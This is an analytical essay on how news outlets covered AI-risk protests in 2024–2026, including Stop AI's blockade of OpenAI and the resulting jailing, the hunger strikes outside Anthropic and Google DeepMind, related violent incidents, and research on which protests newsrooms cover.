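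The District Attorney announced the verdict on 9 June 2026. The two reports that followed, CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* and Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026), relied on her office. CBS News copied the press release's misspelling of "disperse" as "disburse". The release does not mention why the group was protesting, so a reporter who used only the release could have described the padlock and the trespassing but not the reason for them.

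Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days in jail but would serve only seven because each day served counted as two, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Her lawyer said the judge dismissed the business charge over free speech concerns. Stop AI announced the sentence at another press conference, again with about 20 protesters.

The number of stories rose sharply when she went to jail on 14 August. Shugerman (2026), in *At 69, she's the first person jailed for protesting AI*, described her tailoring a pair of jeans and talking to reporters on the eve of her surrender. That story ran in the San Francisco Standard. The Guardian published its own on 16 August, and coverage then appeared in several other countries:

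- India, in NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail Tells OpenAI, Anthropic And Meta To "Regain Your Humanity"*;
- Britain, in IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity*;
- Israel, in ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), whose headline translates as "The first in the world";
- Jordan, in Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026).

On 20 August the American news programme Democracy Now! broadcast Kaufmyn speaking from jail, then interviewed Connor Leahy of the advocacy group ControlAI about the existential threats posed by AI. This led more directly to a national discussion of AI risk itself than any other step in the case.

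Fewer newsrooms did their own reporting than published stories. NDTV credits the Guardian for its account, and IBTimes UK cites the Guardian and uses some of the same quotations. The Human Rights Research Center's *AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash Over AI Intensify* cites an AOL page on the jailing, which may be another copy. A cautious count of distinct stories would include the Standard, the Guardian and Democracy Now!, and perhaps ynet and Al Bawaba. NDTV spells her name "Kaufman", so an archive search for "Kaufmyn" would miss its story.

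The headlines also relied on the doubtful claim that Kaufmyn was the first person jailed for protesting against AI. Reichstadter had been held without bond in the same county's jail in December 2025 after protesting at OpenAI, so Kaufmyn was at most the first to serve a sentence after a conviction. Democracy Now! and IBTimes UK said only that she was "believed to be" the first person jailed.

### How long the coverage lasted and how far it spread

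The table shows the outlets that can be matched to each step. Other stories probably exist, particularly about the subpoena.

| Step | Date | Outlets | Where the coverage appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sit-ins at OpenAI | Autumn 2024 | None matched | Unknown |
| Chained doors | 22 February 2025 | San Francisco Chronicle, FOX 11, KQED | California |
| Subpoena on stage | November 2025 | National headlines, according to KQED and Morgan | National |
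| Reichstadter's arrest and the trial's postponement | 4–5 December 2025 | KQED | Local |
| Start of Kaufmyn's trial | About the start of June 2026 | Gazetteer SF | Local |
| Verdict | 9–10 June 2026 | CBS News, Local News Matters | Local |
| Announcement of the sentence | Summer 2026 | Gazetteer SF | Local |
| Kaufmyn in jail | 14–20 August 2026 | San Francisco Standard, Guardian, NDTV, IBTimes UK, ynet, Al Bawaba, Democracy Now! | International |

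None of PauseAI's one-day demonstrations is known to have produced such a long series of stories. The longest run claimed for one of them is the two weeks of coverage that Elmore described after the 2023 Meta protest. But coverage of the blockade came in short bursts, sometimes months apart. Ordinary court dates usually attracted one or two Bay Area outlets, and most reporters didn't use the hearings as a reason to write about the protest again.

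The long gaps make excess coverage difficult to measure. A two-week count starting on the day of the blockade would miss everything in the table after the second row, while a count extended to Democracy Now!'s broadcast would last 544 days. If daily coverage varies by 2 stories, as assumed in the earlier examples, the total would usually differ from its average by about 2 × √544, or 47 stories, which could hide all the coverage of the case. Coverage of a little-known group varies less than that, but counting a few days around each court date and adding up the results is still safer.

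The timing of the jailing also helped it get coverage, because editors already had reasons to write about AI risk that month. IBTimes UK and NDTV both connected Kaufmyn's case to a letter in which more than 1,000 researchers at leading AI companies warned that AI could advance beyond human understanding or control. IBTimes UK also mentioned Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause. The same jail sentence might have received less coverage a year earlier.

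### The argument over breaking the law

Stop AI's organisers thought a small blockade could show worried people that they could act too. In 2024 the group cited a poll in which 63 per cent of Americans wanted regulators to prevent superintelligent AI. One organiser conceded that answering a poll takes little commitment and that most Americans probably did not feel strongly yet, so the group would also need to publicise what it saw as the companies' recklessness. An acquittal might also have left protesters legally free to keep blocking entrances. By December 2025 the defendants admitted blocking OpenAI, and told KQED that they were going to court to raise awareness rather than to prove their innocence.

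The results up to summer 2026 were modest. Gazetteer SF described the media attention as "scattered" and wrote that Stop AI had struggled to gain traction in San Francisco. A crowd of 20 is more than the three organisers named in 2024, but far short of 12 million. Recruitment might have been equally slow without the blockades, since PauseAI's lawful protests were small too.

The most obvious objection is the legal risk. Kaufmyn faced up to a year in jail, her necessity defence failed, and the court ordered her to stay 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. A group this small cannot easily replace an organiser who is in jail or barred from its main target. Kaufmyn replied that she would accept the consequences and was "just focused on getting the message out". She also said the group had already begun demonstrating at City Hall, because it was politicians who needed to stop the companies. Protesting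 there made the order less damaging, but it also suggests that she no longer saw OpenAI's doors as the best place to protest.

Critics also worried about the movement's reputation. One reader of the 2024 announcement argued that climate protesters could cite extensive scientific work, while Stop AI's claims about extinction went far beyond what most experts believed. Another replied that climate groups had succeeded despite making extinction claims with little scientific support. The organiser broadly agreed with the criticism of the press release and expected it to help improve future texts.

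Stop AI later changed its message. Matthew Hall, who became its leader in autumn 2025, said that when people get too scared "they just kind of shut down". Kaufmyn told Morgan that the group now also talked about autonomous weapons, surveillance and job losses, and did not want its message to be "all doom". A broader message may attract more people, but it makes it easier for reporters to cover Stop AI without discussing AI risk.

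Experts who sympathised with Kaufmyn did not all support her methods. At her press conference, David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, urged people to take direct, non-violent action. He later said that she could become "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". Russell said that she "stood up for her beliefs and is being punished", but IBTimes UK noted that safety researchers' support for her position was not an endorsement of her tactics. Activists were still divided at the end of 2026. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, published by the local news site Mission Local, Pho (2026) described a gap between the urgency of AI safety advocates' warnings and their openness to drastic measures.

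### The lockdown of November 2025

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside. WIRED reported that a member of the communications team had written on Slack that a man from Stop AI "has expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". Police had received a 911 call shortly before 11 a.m. OpenAI's security team later told staff that there was no sign of an active threat, but employees still had to remove their badges on the way out and avoid wearing the company's logo.

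The man was Kirchner, who had posted hours earlier that he was no longer part of Stop AI. Stop AI said he had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's funds, and had made statements renouncing non-violence. Morgan identifies the member as Hall. Stop AI then expelled Kirchner and told the police he might be dangerous.

Accounts of the threat differ. Goldman reports that callers told police Kirchner had threatened to "murder people" at OpenAI's offices. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat, and Morgan traces the lockdown to a precautionary call from one of the group's members. Kirchner disappeared, and nobody in the group had seen him again by the time Kaufmyn's trial began.

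No published count compares the lockdown's coverage with that of the blockades, but the lockdown appears to have reached more people than the chaining of the doors in February. WIRED, a national magazine, broke the story the same day, and at least one other website, Analytics Insight, covered it in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco office after activist threat raises alarm*. Gazetteer SF called Kirchner's disappearance national news. Goldman and Morgan both gave Kirchner several paragraphs and the blockades only a few sentences. The international coverage of Kaufmyn's jailing may have reached as many people as the lockdown, but there is no audience figure for either story.

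The lockdown also affected coverage of the protests. WIRED mentioned the February arrests and the subpoena as background to an alleged threat of violence. Analytics Insight did the same and wrongly reported that protesters in the blockade had chained themselves to the doors. The lockdown happened on the day of a pre-trial hearing for which Kaufmyn and Reichstadter had held a press conference about the dangers of AI, but WIRED's article does not mention the hearing. More than six months later, at the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, the only news outlet present asked about Kirchner. She turned to the livestream camera and pleaded with him to get in touch.

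Stop AI disavowed Kirchner's actions "in the strongest possible terms" and said it had warned security staff at the major AI companies. It also asked him directly to let the group know he was okay. The statement ended with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." One reader objected that this was inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people had feared for their safety. For its last public event of the year, the group held a vigil at City Hall and prayed for the protection of every human life, including the lives of AI company employees.

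PauseAI US condemned violence and stressed that it had never worked with Stop AI. It said it vets signs for any suggestion of violence, including images of blood, and assigns a volunteer to keep the pavement clear. But it acknowledged that Kirchner, then running a group called No AGI, had collaborated on the protest outside OpenAI on 12 February 2024. That was PauseAI's most widely covered protest of the period.

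None of the lockdown stories should count as attention won by protest. They were about an alleged threat from one man, and a protest group gains nothing from a story that presents its former leader as a danger. An archive search for "Stop AI" will still return them, and they can distort the figures for real protests. For example, the usual four-week baseline for Reichstadter's arrest on 4 December would include the lockdown and so understate the excess coverage of his arrest.

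### The attack on Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, who had allegedly also gone to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member of either group, but he had used both groups' online forums.

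According to PauseAI, he had joined its Discord server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. One, from December 2025, read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after receiving a firm yes.

The attack disrupted PauseAI US's lawful campaign. Elmore was travelling to Washington for a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress, and when she landed, people began asking her about the firebombing. Goldman's article was about the questions facing both groups, and it mentions the demonstration mainly as what Elmore had been trying to do. A national business magazine profiled the groups in detail because of a crime that neither had any part in, so it would be wrong to credit the article to protest.

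Goldman also interviewed people who disagreed about the groups' responsibility for violence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI doom claims, argued that constant warnings of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young followers even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, answered such criticism by distinguishing groups that want regulation or a pause from those that want to destroy technology violently. He thought it wrong to blame violence on the existence of campaign groups, and warned that ignoring their concerns could feed resentment.

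Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said some members had become anxious about being associated with the attack. She thought this made non-violent organising more important, because it would "give people something other than violence to do". Elmore expected the confusion between peaceful activists and violent individuals to fade as the public learned more about AI.

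## The September 2025 hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Nearly all the stories about the hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind that can be dated to September 2025 appeared in the first half of the month. The longest fast went on until the end of September, but only one of those stories comes from the last two weeks. Coverage fell even though a hunger strike should give reporters a reason to return every day, since the danger to the striker's health grows the longer it lasts. The men put up signs showing how many days they had gone without food. Stop AI's blockade gave reporters a reason to return only occasionally, when there were court dates.

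### Who fasted, and for how long

On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, the Stop AI co-founder then awaiting trial over the blockade at OpenAI, set up a folding chair and a chalkboard outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco and began a hunger strike, taking only water, electrolytes and vitamins. In 2022 he had fasted for two weeks outside the offices of the mayor of Miami-Dade County over climate change. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London are calling for an end*, he left a letter for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with a security guard in the lobby, and planned to fast until Amodei agreed to meet him. Morgan reports that he stopped after 30 days and that Anthropic did not respond.

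Michaël Trazzi, a 29-year-old former AI safety researcher who makes short videos about AI policy, began his own fast outside Google DeepMind in London on 5 September in support of Reichstadter. On 11 September, his seventh day, he announced that he had fainted and was stopping on the advice of two doctors.

Denys Sheremet, who had dropped out of a master's degree in AI in Amsterdam, joined Trazzi on the third day, 7 September. Waite (2025), who interviewed both men outside the building the next day for the culture magazine Dazed, gives that date in *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI 'catastrophe'*. Pulse's undated video summary, *AI Safety Activists Launch Hunger Strike at Google DeepMind*, says Sheremet started on 5 September and led the strike, with Trazzi joining him briefly. Waite's account is the better one because he was there. Sheremet had said he would fast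 for one to three weeks. He was still fasting on 13 September, when the Standard's reporter watched him compare experiences with Reichstadter over FaceTime, and if he kept to his plan he had finished by about 27 September.

A fourth man fasted in India. Transformer included India in its count of hunger strikers, but neither the Standard's article, which refers to three men, nor Waite's mentions him.

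Reports also differ on Reichstadter's age. Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes outside the offices* (2025) gave it as 45 after a phone interview. The Standard and Morgan, whose reporters met him, gave the same age, as did Goldman's April article in Fortune (2026). Eulerpool's *Dramatic Hunger Strike Against Uncontrolled AI Development* (2025) gave 56, but it reads like a rewrite of someone else's story. The first-hand figure of 45 is almost certainly right.

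Business Insider also introduced him as the founder of Stop AI without mentioning that he had left. Morgan dates his departure to August 2025, after internal disputes, so the fast was his own project. Anyone who counted every archive mention of Stop AI in September would wrongly credit the group with his protest.

### What the strikers demanded

Reichstadter asked Anthropic to stop endangering lives by developing AI and to use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations. He also asked Amodei to explain why he believed he had the right to risk other people's lives. Anthropic could hardly agree to the first request and stay in business in its present form.

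Trazzi's demand was much smaller. In an open letter, he asked Demis Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models, the most capable AI systems, if all the other major AI companies in the West and China did the same. The condition was meant to answer the objection that a company pausing alone would fall behind. Hassabis could make the statement without stopping any work. Trazzi told Business Insider that if enough leaders said it publicly, "then you get global coordination around a pause". He told Waite that he had looked for something Hassabis might agree to within a couple of weeks.

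Coverage often left out the condition, which was hard to fit into a caption. A caption in Business Insider said that Trazzi was "demanding a halt to AI development", although the article below it quoted him correctly. The site's second piece, *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (2025), was a first-person essay edited from a conversation with Trazzi. The summary at the top said he was urging Hassabis to halt new releases, and it too left out the other companies. Trazzi complained to Waite that "a lot of people have misinterpreted this".

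The contrast between the executives' warnings and their work did come across. Hassabis and Amodei had both signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Seven months before the strike, Hassabis said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) that racing makes it harder to keep AI safe. Sheremet said that people who say such things should act accordingly. The strikers could therefore make their case from the executives' own words, and reporters could write about the mismatch without deciding whether the extinction argument was sound.

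### When the stories appeared

No news story can be matched to the first six days, when Reichstadter was striking alone or had just been joined by Trazzi. Activists spread the news themselves. Remmelt (2025) reposted Trazzi's opening statement on LessWrong on 6 September in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*. Business Insider published its first article on 7 or 8 September. By then there were strikers in two countries and Reichstadter had completed a week, so it is unclear whether the protest became newsworthy because it had spread or because it had lasted.

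Several websites then rewrote that article. *Activists launch hunger strikes outside DeepMind and Anthropic offices*, by midian182 on TechSpot, credited Business Insider for the interviews and added a paragraph about the 1,100 people who had signed the pause letter of March 2023. The Hans India's *Activists Launch Hunger Strike Against AI Development Outside Google DeepMind and Anthropic* also relied on the Business Insider interview. Gadget Review, which tells readers that AI helps shape its content, published *Protesters Target Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Literally Starving Themselves*, by Landes. It included Amodei's warning about jobs from the Business Insider article and added the 1,100 signatures. Landes also called the fasts "water-only", although Business Insider had mentioned the electrolytes and vitamins.

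Waite's article came out on 11 September, the day Trazzi stopped. The Standard published its article on 14 September. Its reporter had gone to Howard Street on the Friday expecting to listen in on a call with Trazzi, but learned that he was no longer fasting.

The Telegraph's story is harder to date. *Hey, No Gain without Pain. Very Googley* (Murrell, 2025), a blog post of 6 October, gives the headline as "Anti-AI Doom Prophets Launch Hunger Strike Outside Google" and the writer as Matthew Field. The post mentions Sheremet, which suggests that Field wrote the story after 7 September. The post also includes a Reichstadter quotation that is not in Business Insider or the Standard, so Field probably did his own reporting.

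Coverage by the other well-known outlets is documented only in lists. Morgan names Futurism and The Verge, while Trazzi names The Verge, Sky News and Le Monde in *Funding gap to pay for a video editor and scriptwriter*. Neither list gives dates, and Trazzi, who was raising money for a film about the strike at the time, misdated the strike to September 2024.

| Date in 2025 | Outlet | Kind of story | Main subject |
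|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 September | Business Insider | Original, from interviews | Reichstadter and Trazzi |
| About 8–9 September | Business Insider | First-person essay from an interview | Trazzi |
| About 8–9 September | TechSpot | Rewrite | Reichstadter and Trazzi |
| Second week of September | The Hans India | Rewrite | Reichstadter and Trazzi |
| Second week of September | Gadget Review | Rewrite | Reichstadter and Trazzi |
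| 11 September | Dazed | Original, reported on the spot | Trazzi and Sheremet |
| 14 September | The San Francisco Standard | Original, reported on the spot | Reichstadter and Sheremet |
| Between 7 September and 6 October | The Telegraph | Probably original | All three |
| After 11 September | Pulse | Video summary | Sheremet |
| 26 September | Eulerpool | Rewrite | Reichstadter |
| No date | The Verge, Futurism, Sky News, Le Monde | Unknown | Unknown |

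That makes thirteen outlets, nearly twice as many as PauseAI named for its most widely covered demonstration. Only four of the pieces are clearly original, two of them from Business Insider. Counting every archived copy would give a higher total, because at least two blogs reposted Business Insider's articles.

All four original pieces appeared between 7 and 14 September, which suggests that a long fast did not keep producing stories at the same rate. Reichstadter fasted for another sixteen days after the Standard's article, but the only dated story from that period is Eulerpool's rewrite, which reported that he had reached day 24. Its description of couriers taking food into the building suggests that another reporter had visited him, so there was probably at least one more original story in late September. No story in the list reports the end of his fast. The undated items could change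 this picture, particularly if The Verge, Sky News and Le Monde all published theirs late. Pulse shows that Sheremet, at least, still attracted some interest after Trazzi had gone home.

The early stories reported new developments, such as a second city or a new striker. The day count alone seems to have given reporters little reason to write. The growing danger to the strikers may also have discouraged some editors, since many newsrooms are careful about covering self-harm, although no editor has said so about this case.

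It is therefore better to count archived coverage separately for each week. On the earlier assumption about daily variation, chance would usually move a 30-day total by about 11 stories, more than the eight in the table dated September. A book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone also came out that month, so a rise in general coverage of AI risk in late September would be weak evidence that the fast had an effect.

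### What readers learned about AI risk

The hunger strikes did better than most earlier protests, including PauseAI's at OpenAI in February 2024, at getting the extinction argument into the news. The Standard's article opened with the threat AI could pose to human existence and later quoted the 2023 statement. Waite mentioned extinction in his first paragraph and let Sheremet explain why he thought Hassabis's position was inconsistent. Business Insider's headline was about "superhuman" AI, but the executive warning it quoted at greatest length was Amodei's forecast that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear.

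One reason may be that a reporter can write that demonstrators dislike a military contract without explaining further, but a man who has stopped eating needs a motive that seems serious enough. The strikers also said less about other harms than many PauseAI demonstrators did. But Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist who sat with Reichstadter and was considering a fast of her own, told the Standard that she was worried about jobs, privacy and the environmental cost of data centres.

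Not every report was sympathetic. The Telegraph's phrase "doom prophets" made the men sound like cranks, although the passage Murrell quotes from the article was mostly about the companies. Field pointed out that Hassabis and Altman had warned of extinction while investing hundreds of billions in new models. Pulse added that many experts considered the risks hypothetical. Murrell thought that bias, job losses and surveillance were perhaps the real issues to protest about, so readers of that post would have learned of the strike through an argument against its main claim.

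Readers' comments under the TechSpot article were mostly scornful. One asked who was paying for the protest, and another said that a hunger strike would change nothing but his weight. A third doubted that the strikers would last anywhere near 20 days. Reichstadter did, but Trazzi did not. One commenter defended them, saying that the point of a hunger strike is to bring attention to something. He rolled his eyes at the talk of humanity ending but thought the worry about AI's effect on society was reasonable.

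### The dispute over whether to fast

Some of the most detailed criticism came from people who already cared about AI risk. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many such people write, argued that a hunger strike can either attract public attention or force its target to act. The commenter ruled out forcing the target to act and thought public attention highly unlikely, because AI safety was not close to becoming a major public issue and Anthropic was not even the most famous company to choose. The commenter thought the strike would mainly impress people who already agreed with it, and perhaps encourage some of them to harm themselves in the same way. Another commenter, who had reviewed the research on large non-violent protests, put the chance that such protests work at about 90 per cent, but was unsure whether that evidence applied to hunger strikes.

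Mikhail Samin, who shares the strikers' fear of AI and had spoken to Reichstadter before the strike, wished they had not started. He thought a hunger strike needs either a demand the target might grant or a target who will look like a villain for refusing, and that a few outsiders asking Anthropic to abandon its business had neither. He also expected little publicity, because American media rarely cover hunger strikes widely. If the strikes did become famous, he thought they would probably make the cause look extreme, because people would not learn from seeing a man refuse food why scientists think AI could kill everyone.

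Trazzi replied within a few days of starting his strike. He said that Samin's points applied mostly to Reichstadter, that Business Insider had already published two pieces, and that he had given three more interviews in the previous 24 hours. He believed the London strike was doing good and offered to discuss it again at the end of the year. Samin said he would change his mind somewhat if any of the coverage went viral in the United States with a good message.

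Others in the discussion debated the strategy. One person, who had talked to Trazzi beforehand, thought that DeepMind should ignore a striker who was not willing to die, and that a striker who did die would do more harm than good. Trazzi's main answer had been that if he fasted, other people might too. Another commenter was sceptical of hunger strikes but admired the demand. This commenter thought DeepMind would give up almost nothing by accepting it, because the other companies would never agree, and that its acceptance would be a publicity victory for people who wanted a pause. Samin objected that the statement would change nothing if the other companies would never agree. He would have preferred Trazzi to ask Hassabis to call on governments to stop everyone.

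The dated list counts against the Effective Altruism Forum critic. Business Insider, Dazed and The Telegraph are not aimed at people who already worry about AI risk, and Waite interviewed a student passing by who called the strike "really shocking and interesting". The critic may have been right that Anthropic was a weak target for publicity, since nobody is known to have covered the strike there until a second one had begun outside Google DeepMind. The list does not show how many members of the public noticed.

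Samin's forecast about the American media looks better, and by the test he set, Trazzi had not yet given him a reason to change his mind. The list contains no American television network or national newspaper. The Standard is a local outlet, and Business Insider, The Verge and Futurism mostly reach readers interested in business or technology. The general news organisations on the list are British and French, apart from The Hans India, which published a rewrite.

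He was also right that Anthropic would not give in. Reichstadter fasted for 30 days without getting the meeting he had asked for or any of his three demands. The worry that the strikes would make the cause look extreme is harder to judge. The TechSpot comments and the Telegraph headline support it, but Dazed and the Standard ran long, respectful articles, and no poll asked people about the strikes.

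Trazzi's early evidence was weaker than he suggested, because both published pieces came from the same outlet, but he correctly expected more to follow. He was also right that one striker could bring in another, since Reichstadter had inspired him and Sheremet had come from Amsterdam to join him. But Trazzi underestimated the risk to his health. In the same exchange, he had called the strikes relatively safe given their length so far, and he fainted within days.

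### The documentary

Trazzi gave a fuller answer on 8 January 2026 with a 22-minute film. In *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* (Trazzi, 2026), he called the film the best follow-up he could offer to Samin. He said DeepMind employees had supported the protest internally. Waite had seen a little of this support in September, when several researchers from DeepMind and from Meta's nearby offices stopped to talk, though many more walked past looking at the ground.

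The film cost about $13,500 in payments to contractors, of which $4,500 came from a private donor and Manifund, a website where people fund small projects. By Trazzi's count, it got 87,000 views and 2,600 hours of watch time. That is an average of about 1 minute 48 seconds per view, or 8 per cent of the film. The total watch time equals about 7,100 full viewings. The film cost about 16 cents per view, or about $1.90 for the equivalent of a full viewing.

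The film still drew attention to the strike four months after the fast, when reporters had moved on, and it could explain the conditional demand at length. But it presented Trazzi's version of events, so its view count is better evidence of how well the film was promoted than of independent interest in the protest.

### Hassabis's answer in Davos

Trazzi considers the film's main effect to be an answer Hassabis gave twelve days later, on 20 January 2026, when Emily Chang of Bloomberg interviewed him at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?*, she asked whether he would advocate for a pause, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied. He described his old hope that scientists would complete the last steps to AGI together, in an international body like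 CERN, the European physics laboratory. He added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards.

The exchange came very close to what Trazzi had fasted for. Chang's question contained the same condition as Trazzi's open letter, and Hassabis answered yes. But Hassabis agreed to advocate for a pause in a hypothetical case, which is weaker than committing DeepMind to stop. Trazzi's summary, that Hassabis "said he would pause if everyone else also pauses", slightly overstates his answer.

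The evidence that the strike led to the question is the timing, the similar wording and private comments to Trazzi. He says that friends at DeepMind sent him many comments after the film came out. From this he assumes that people at the company watched it, and that it either put pressure on Hassabis or led someone to ask the journalist to raise the subject. Neither Chang nor Hassabis is known to have confirmed this, and neither mentioned the strike in the exchange that Nonzero quotes.

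There are also simpler explanations. The idea of a pause had been familiar since the open letter of March 2023, and any interviewer preparing for Hassabis could have thought of the question. His answer was not new. He had told Axios the previous February that rules to control AI only work if most nations agree to them. Explaining why he had refused to sign the 2023 letter, he said a pause would be useless unless the whole world joined, including China. The subject also came up at another Davos event that week, where Amodei said that slowing down would be better for the world but was unrealistic. Nobody appears to attribute that remark to Reichstadter's month-long fast outside Amodei's office.

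The strike may have made the question slightly more likely, but no public evidence shows that it did. Such evidence could still appear, for example if Chang or one of her producers said where the question came from.

The answer attracted attention mainly from people who already wanted a pause. Nonzero reported an "online ovation" from AI safety advocates, and remarked that the answer was easy to give because nobody expected the other companies to agree. The sceptical commenter had made much the same point in September when praising the demand. Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), a detailed summary of the 26-minute interview, covers robots, China and the meaning of work but leaves out the question about a pause.

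Campaigners soon used Hassabis's answer. At its London march in February 2026, PauseAI (2026) said that he had already supported a pause in principle, and called on the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to do the same. Stop the AI Race, the group behind Trazzi's marches in 2026, quotes "I think so" on its website and now makes Trazzi's original demand of the head of every major AI company. In July, Financial Express (2026) reported on one of those marches and described Trazzi as the man who first gained attention for a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind. The paper said he had demanded a freeze on AI development, but did not mention the condition attached to that demand.

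## Why newsrooms covered some protests and ignored others

When about 60 people protested outside Google DeepMind in June 2025, one local paper reported it. Just over two months later, thirteen outlets covered the hunger strikes by three men there and at Anthropic. Turnout can't explain that difference. Since the 1970s, sociologists have studied how newsrooms choose which protests to cover, and their findings explain some of it.

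### How a protest becomes a story

An editor first has to hear about the protest, either through an organiser's press release or phone call or because it takes place where reporters already work. *How Events Enter the Public Sphere* (Oliver and Myers, 1999) points out that a reporter who covers city hall every day will notice a protest on its steps and may miss one across town. The editor then judges whether the protest is news. Journalism students learn to look for importance, human drama, conflict, novelty, timeliness and closeness to home. If the editor decides to cover the protest, a reporter still has to be free to get there and write before the deadline. After one outlet publishes, others can copy the story with little work, as several did with Business Insider's interviews with the hunger strikers.

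Most protests probably never have a reporter assigned to them. Nobody knows how often editors hadn't heard of a protest and how often they had but declined to cover it, because researchers usually have only a police record and a published story, and nothing from the newsroom. Wynd Kaufmyn blamed short notice when a single outlet came to her press conference before the Stop AI trial. It is less clear why no known story covered the first days of Guido Reichstadter's fast at Anthropic, since he was outside the building every day.

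Organisers who understand how newsrooms choose stories can plan protests to attract coverage. In *From the Street to the Screen*, Wouters retells the case of an anti-nuclear weapons group that chose to protest at a weapons plant on a summer day when little else was happening. The group told newsrooms to expect some violence, and one television station sent three crews. Five protesters jumped a fence and threw red paint on a wall, and the police arrested them. The reporters covered the protest even though they knew they were following the group's script.

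Researchers disagree about how much professional publicity helps. In one study that Wouters reviews, environmental groups that sent more press releases and kept in touch with reporters got into the news more often. In another, journalists preferred activists who seemed authentic, meaning amateurs with moral authority and a personal connection to the issue. Several of the longer articles about AI protesters fit the second finding, including Politico's profile of PauseAI and the San Francisco Standard's story about Kaufmyn. If journalists prefer amateurs, the press director PauseAI hoped to hire could have made the group less interesting to reporters, even while making it easier for them to reach.

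### What police records show

To measure how selective newsrooms are, researchers need a list of protests that doesn't come from the news, such as police permits and logs. *Images of protest* (McCarthy, McPhail and Smith, 1996) compared police records of demonstrations in Washington, D.C., in 1982 and 1991 with coverage in The Washington Post, The New York Times and three national television networks. According to Wouters, the records contained 3,065 events. The Post covered 6.9 per cent of them, the Times 3.0 per cent and television 2.1 per cent. The best predictors of coverage were the size of the demonstration and how much attention the media were already paying to its issue.

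Those percentages understate an ordinary rally's chances of coverage. Oliver and Myers note that the Washington team counted people handing out leaflets, who hardly ever make the news. In their own study of Madison, Wisconsin, in 1994, they found 127 permits for literature tables, none of which the papers mentioned. They left those out and searched two local dailies for the other 382 public events in the police records, from parades to protests. The papers covered 32 per cent of these events and 44 per cent of the 49 that took a standard protest form. They covered seven of nine rallies and all five commercial promotions, but only eight of 24 protests without a permit.

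Coverage rates vary widely between places. In the studies that Wouters compares, local papers covered 38 per cent of protests in the German city of Freiburg and 63 per cent in four Swiss cities. National papers covered 4.6 per cent of the Freiburg protests and 51 per cent of the Swiss ones. For his own study, Wouters matched 4,582 protests in Brussels police files from 2003 to 2010 with the evening news on Belgium's main public and commercial channels. About 11 per cent appeared on at least one channel, and the size of the protest again mattered most. PauseAI's five-person protest in Brussels in 2023 would have fallen into his smallest category, protests of 25 people or fewer.

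Newsrooms are also more likely to cover events nearby. *Where Do We Stand with Newspaper Data?* (Ortiz, Myers and colleagues, 2005) cites a finding that The New York Times was thirty times more likely to report an event in New York City than one elsewhere. That helps explain why the Islington Tribune kept covering protests in King's Cross that national papers ignored.

The evidence on law-breaking is mixed. Arrests made coverage more likely in Switzerland and Minsk, but not in Madison. Disruptive protests in Brussels were more likely to get on television, and got more airtime when they did. But illegal or unpermitted protests in Switzerland and Madison got less coverage than others, apparently because they caught reporters by surprise. A group that plans to break the law for publicity therefore needs to tell the press beforehand. Stop AI announced its first sit-in, in October 2024, in advance,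 but no outlet's coverage can be matched to it.

Breaking the law can also change what the story is about. For *From Protest to Agenda-Building* (2001), Smith, McCarthy and colleagues had coders read 635 news reports on protests in Washington. About 34 per cent were mainly about the event, 24 per cent were mainly about the issue, and most of the rest mixed the two. Reports that involved arrests, violence or counter-demonstrators focused more on the event and less on the issue, and tended to favour the authorities. The stories about Kaufmyn's conviction fit this pattern, but FOX 11's report on the blockade does not, since it opened with extinction.

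All these rates may be too low for a new movement. Earl, Martin and colleagues (2004), in *The Use of Newspaper Data in the Study of Collective Action*, observe that most of the research covers places and periods in which protest had become routine, and that newspapers may report more of it where it is unusual. Protests against extinction by AI were unusual in 2023. Ortiz and colleagues are more pessimistic about newspaper data, concluding that newsrooms' biases differ so much between outlets, periods and places that researchers cannot reliably correct for them. Readers can reasonably expect a larger or closer AI protest to get more coverage, but they should not use the figures from this research to estimate how much more.

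*All the Movements Fit to Print* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2009) studied which movements The New York Times covered during the twentieth century. It found that disruption, resources and an enforced policy were together enough to explain why some movements appeared in the paper daily. Amenta's research for a larger project, described on the Russell Sage Foundation's website, covers more than 1,500 American organisations in four national papers. The labour movement got by far the most coverage, particularly in the 1930s. AI protesters caused some disruption but had very little money and no binding pause to defend, so this research gives no reason to expect daily coverage of them. It does not predict whether a single protest will get a story.

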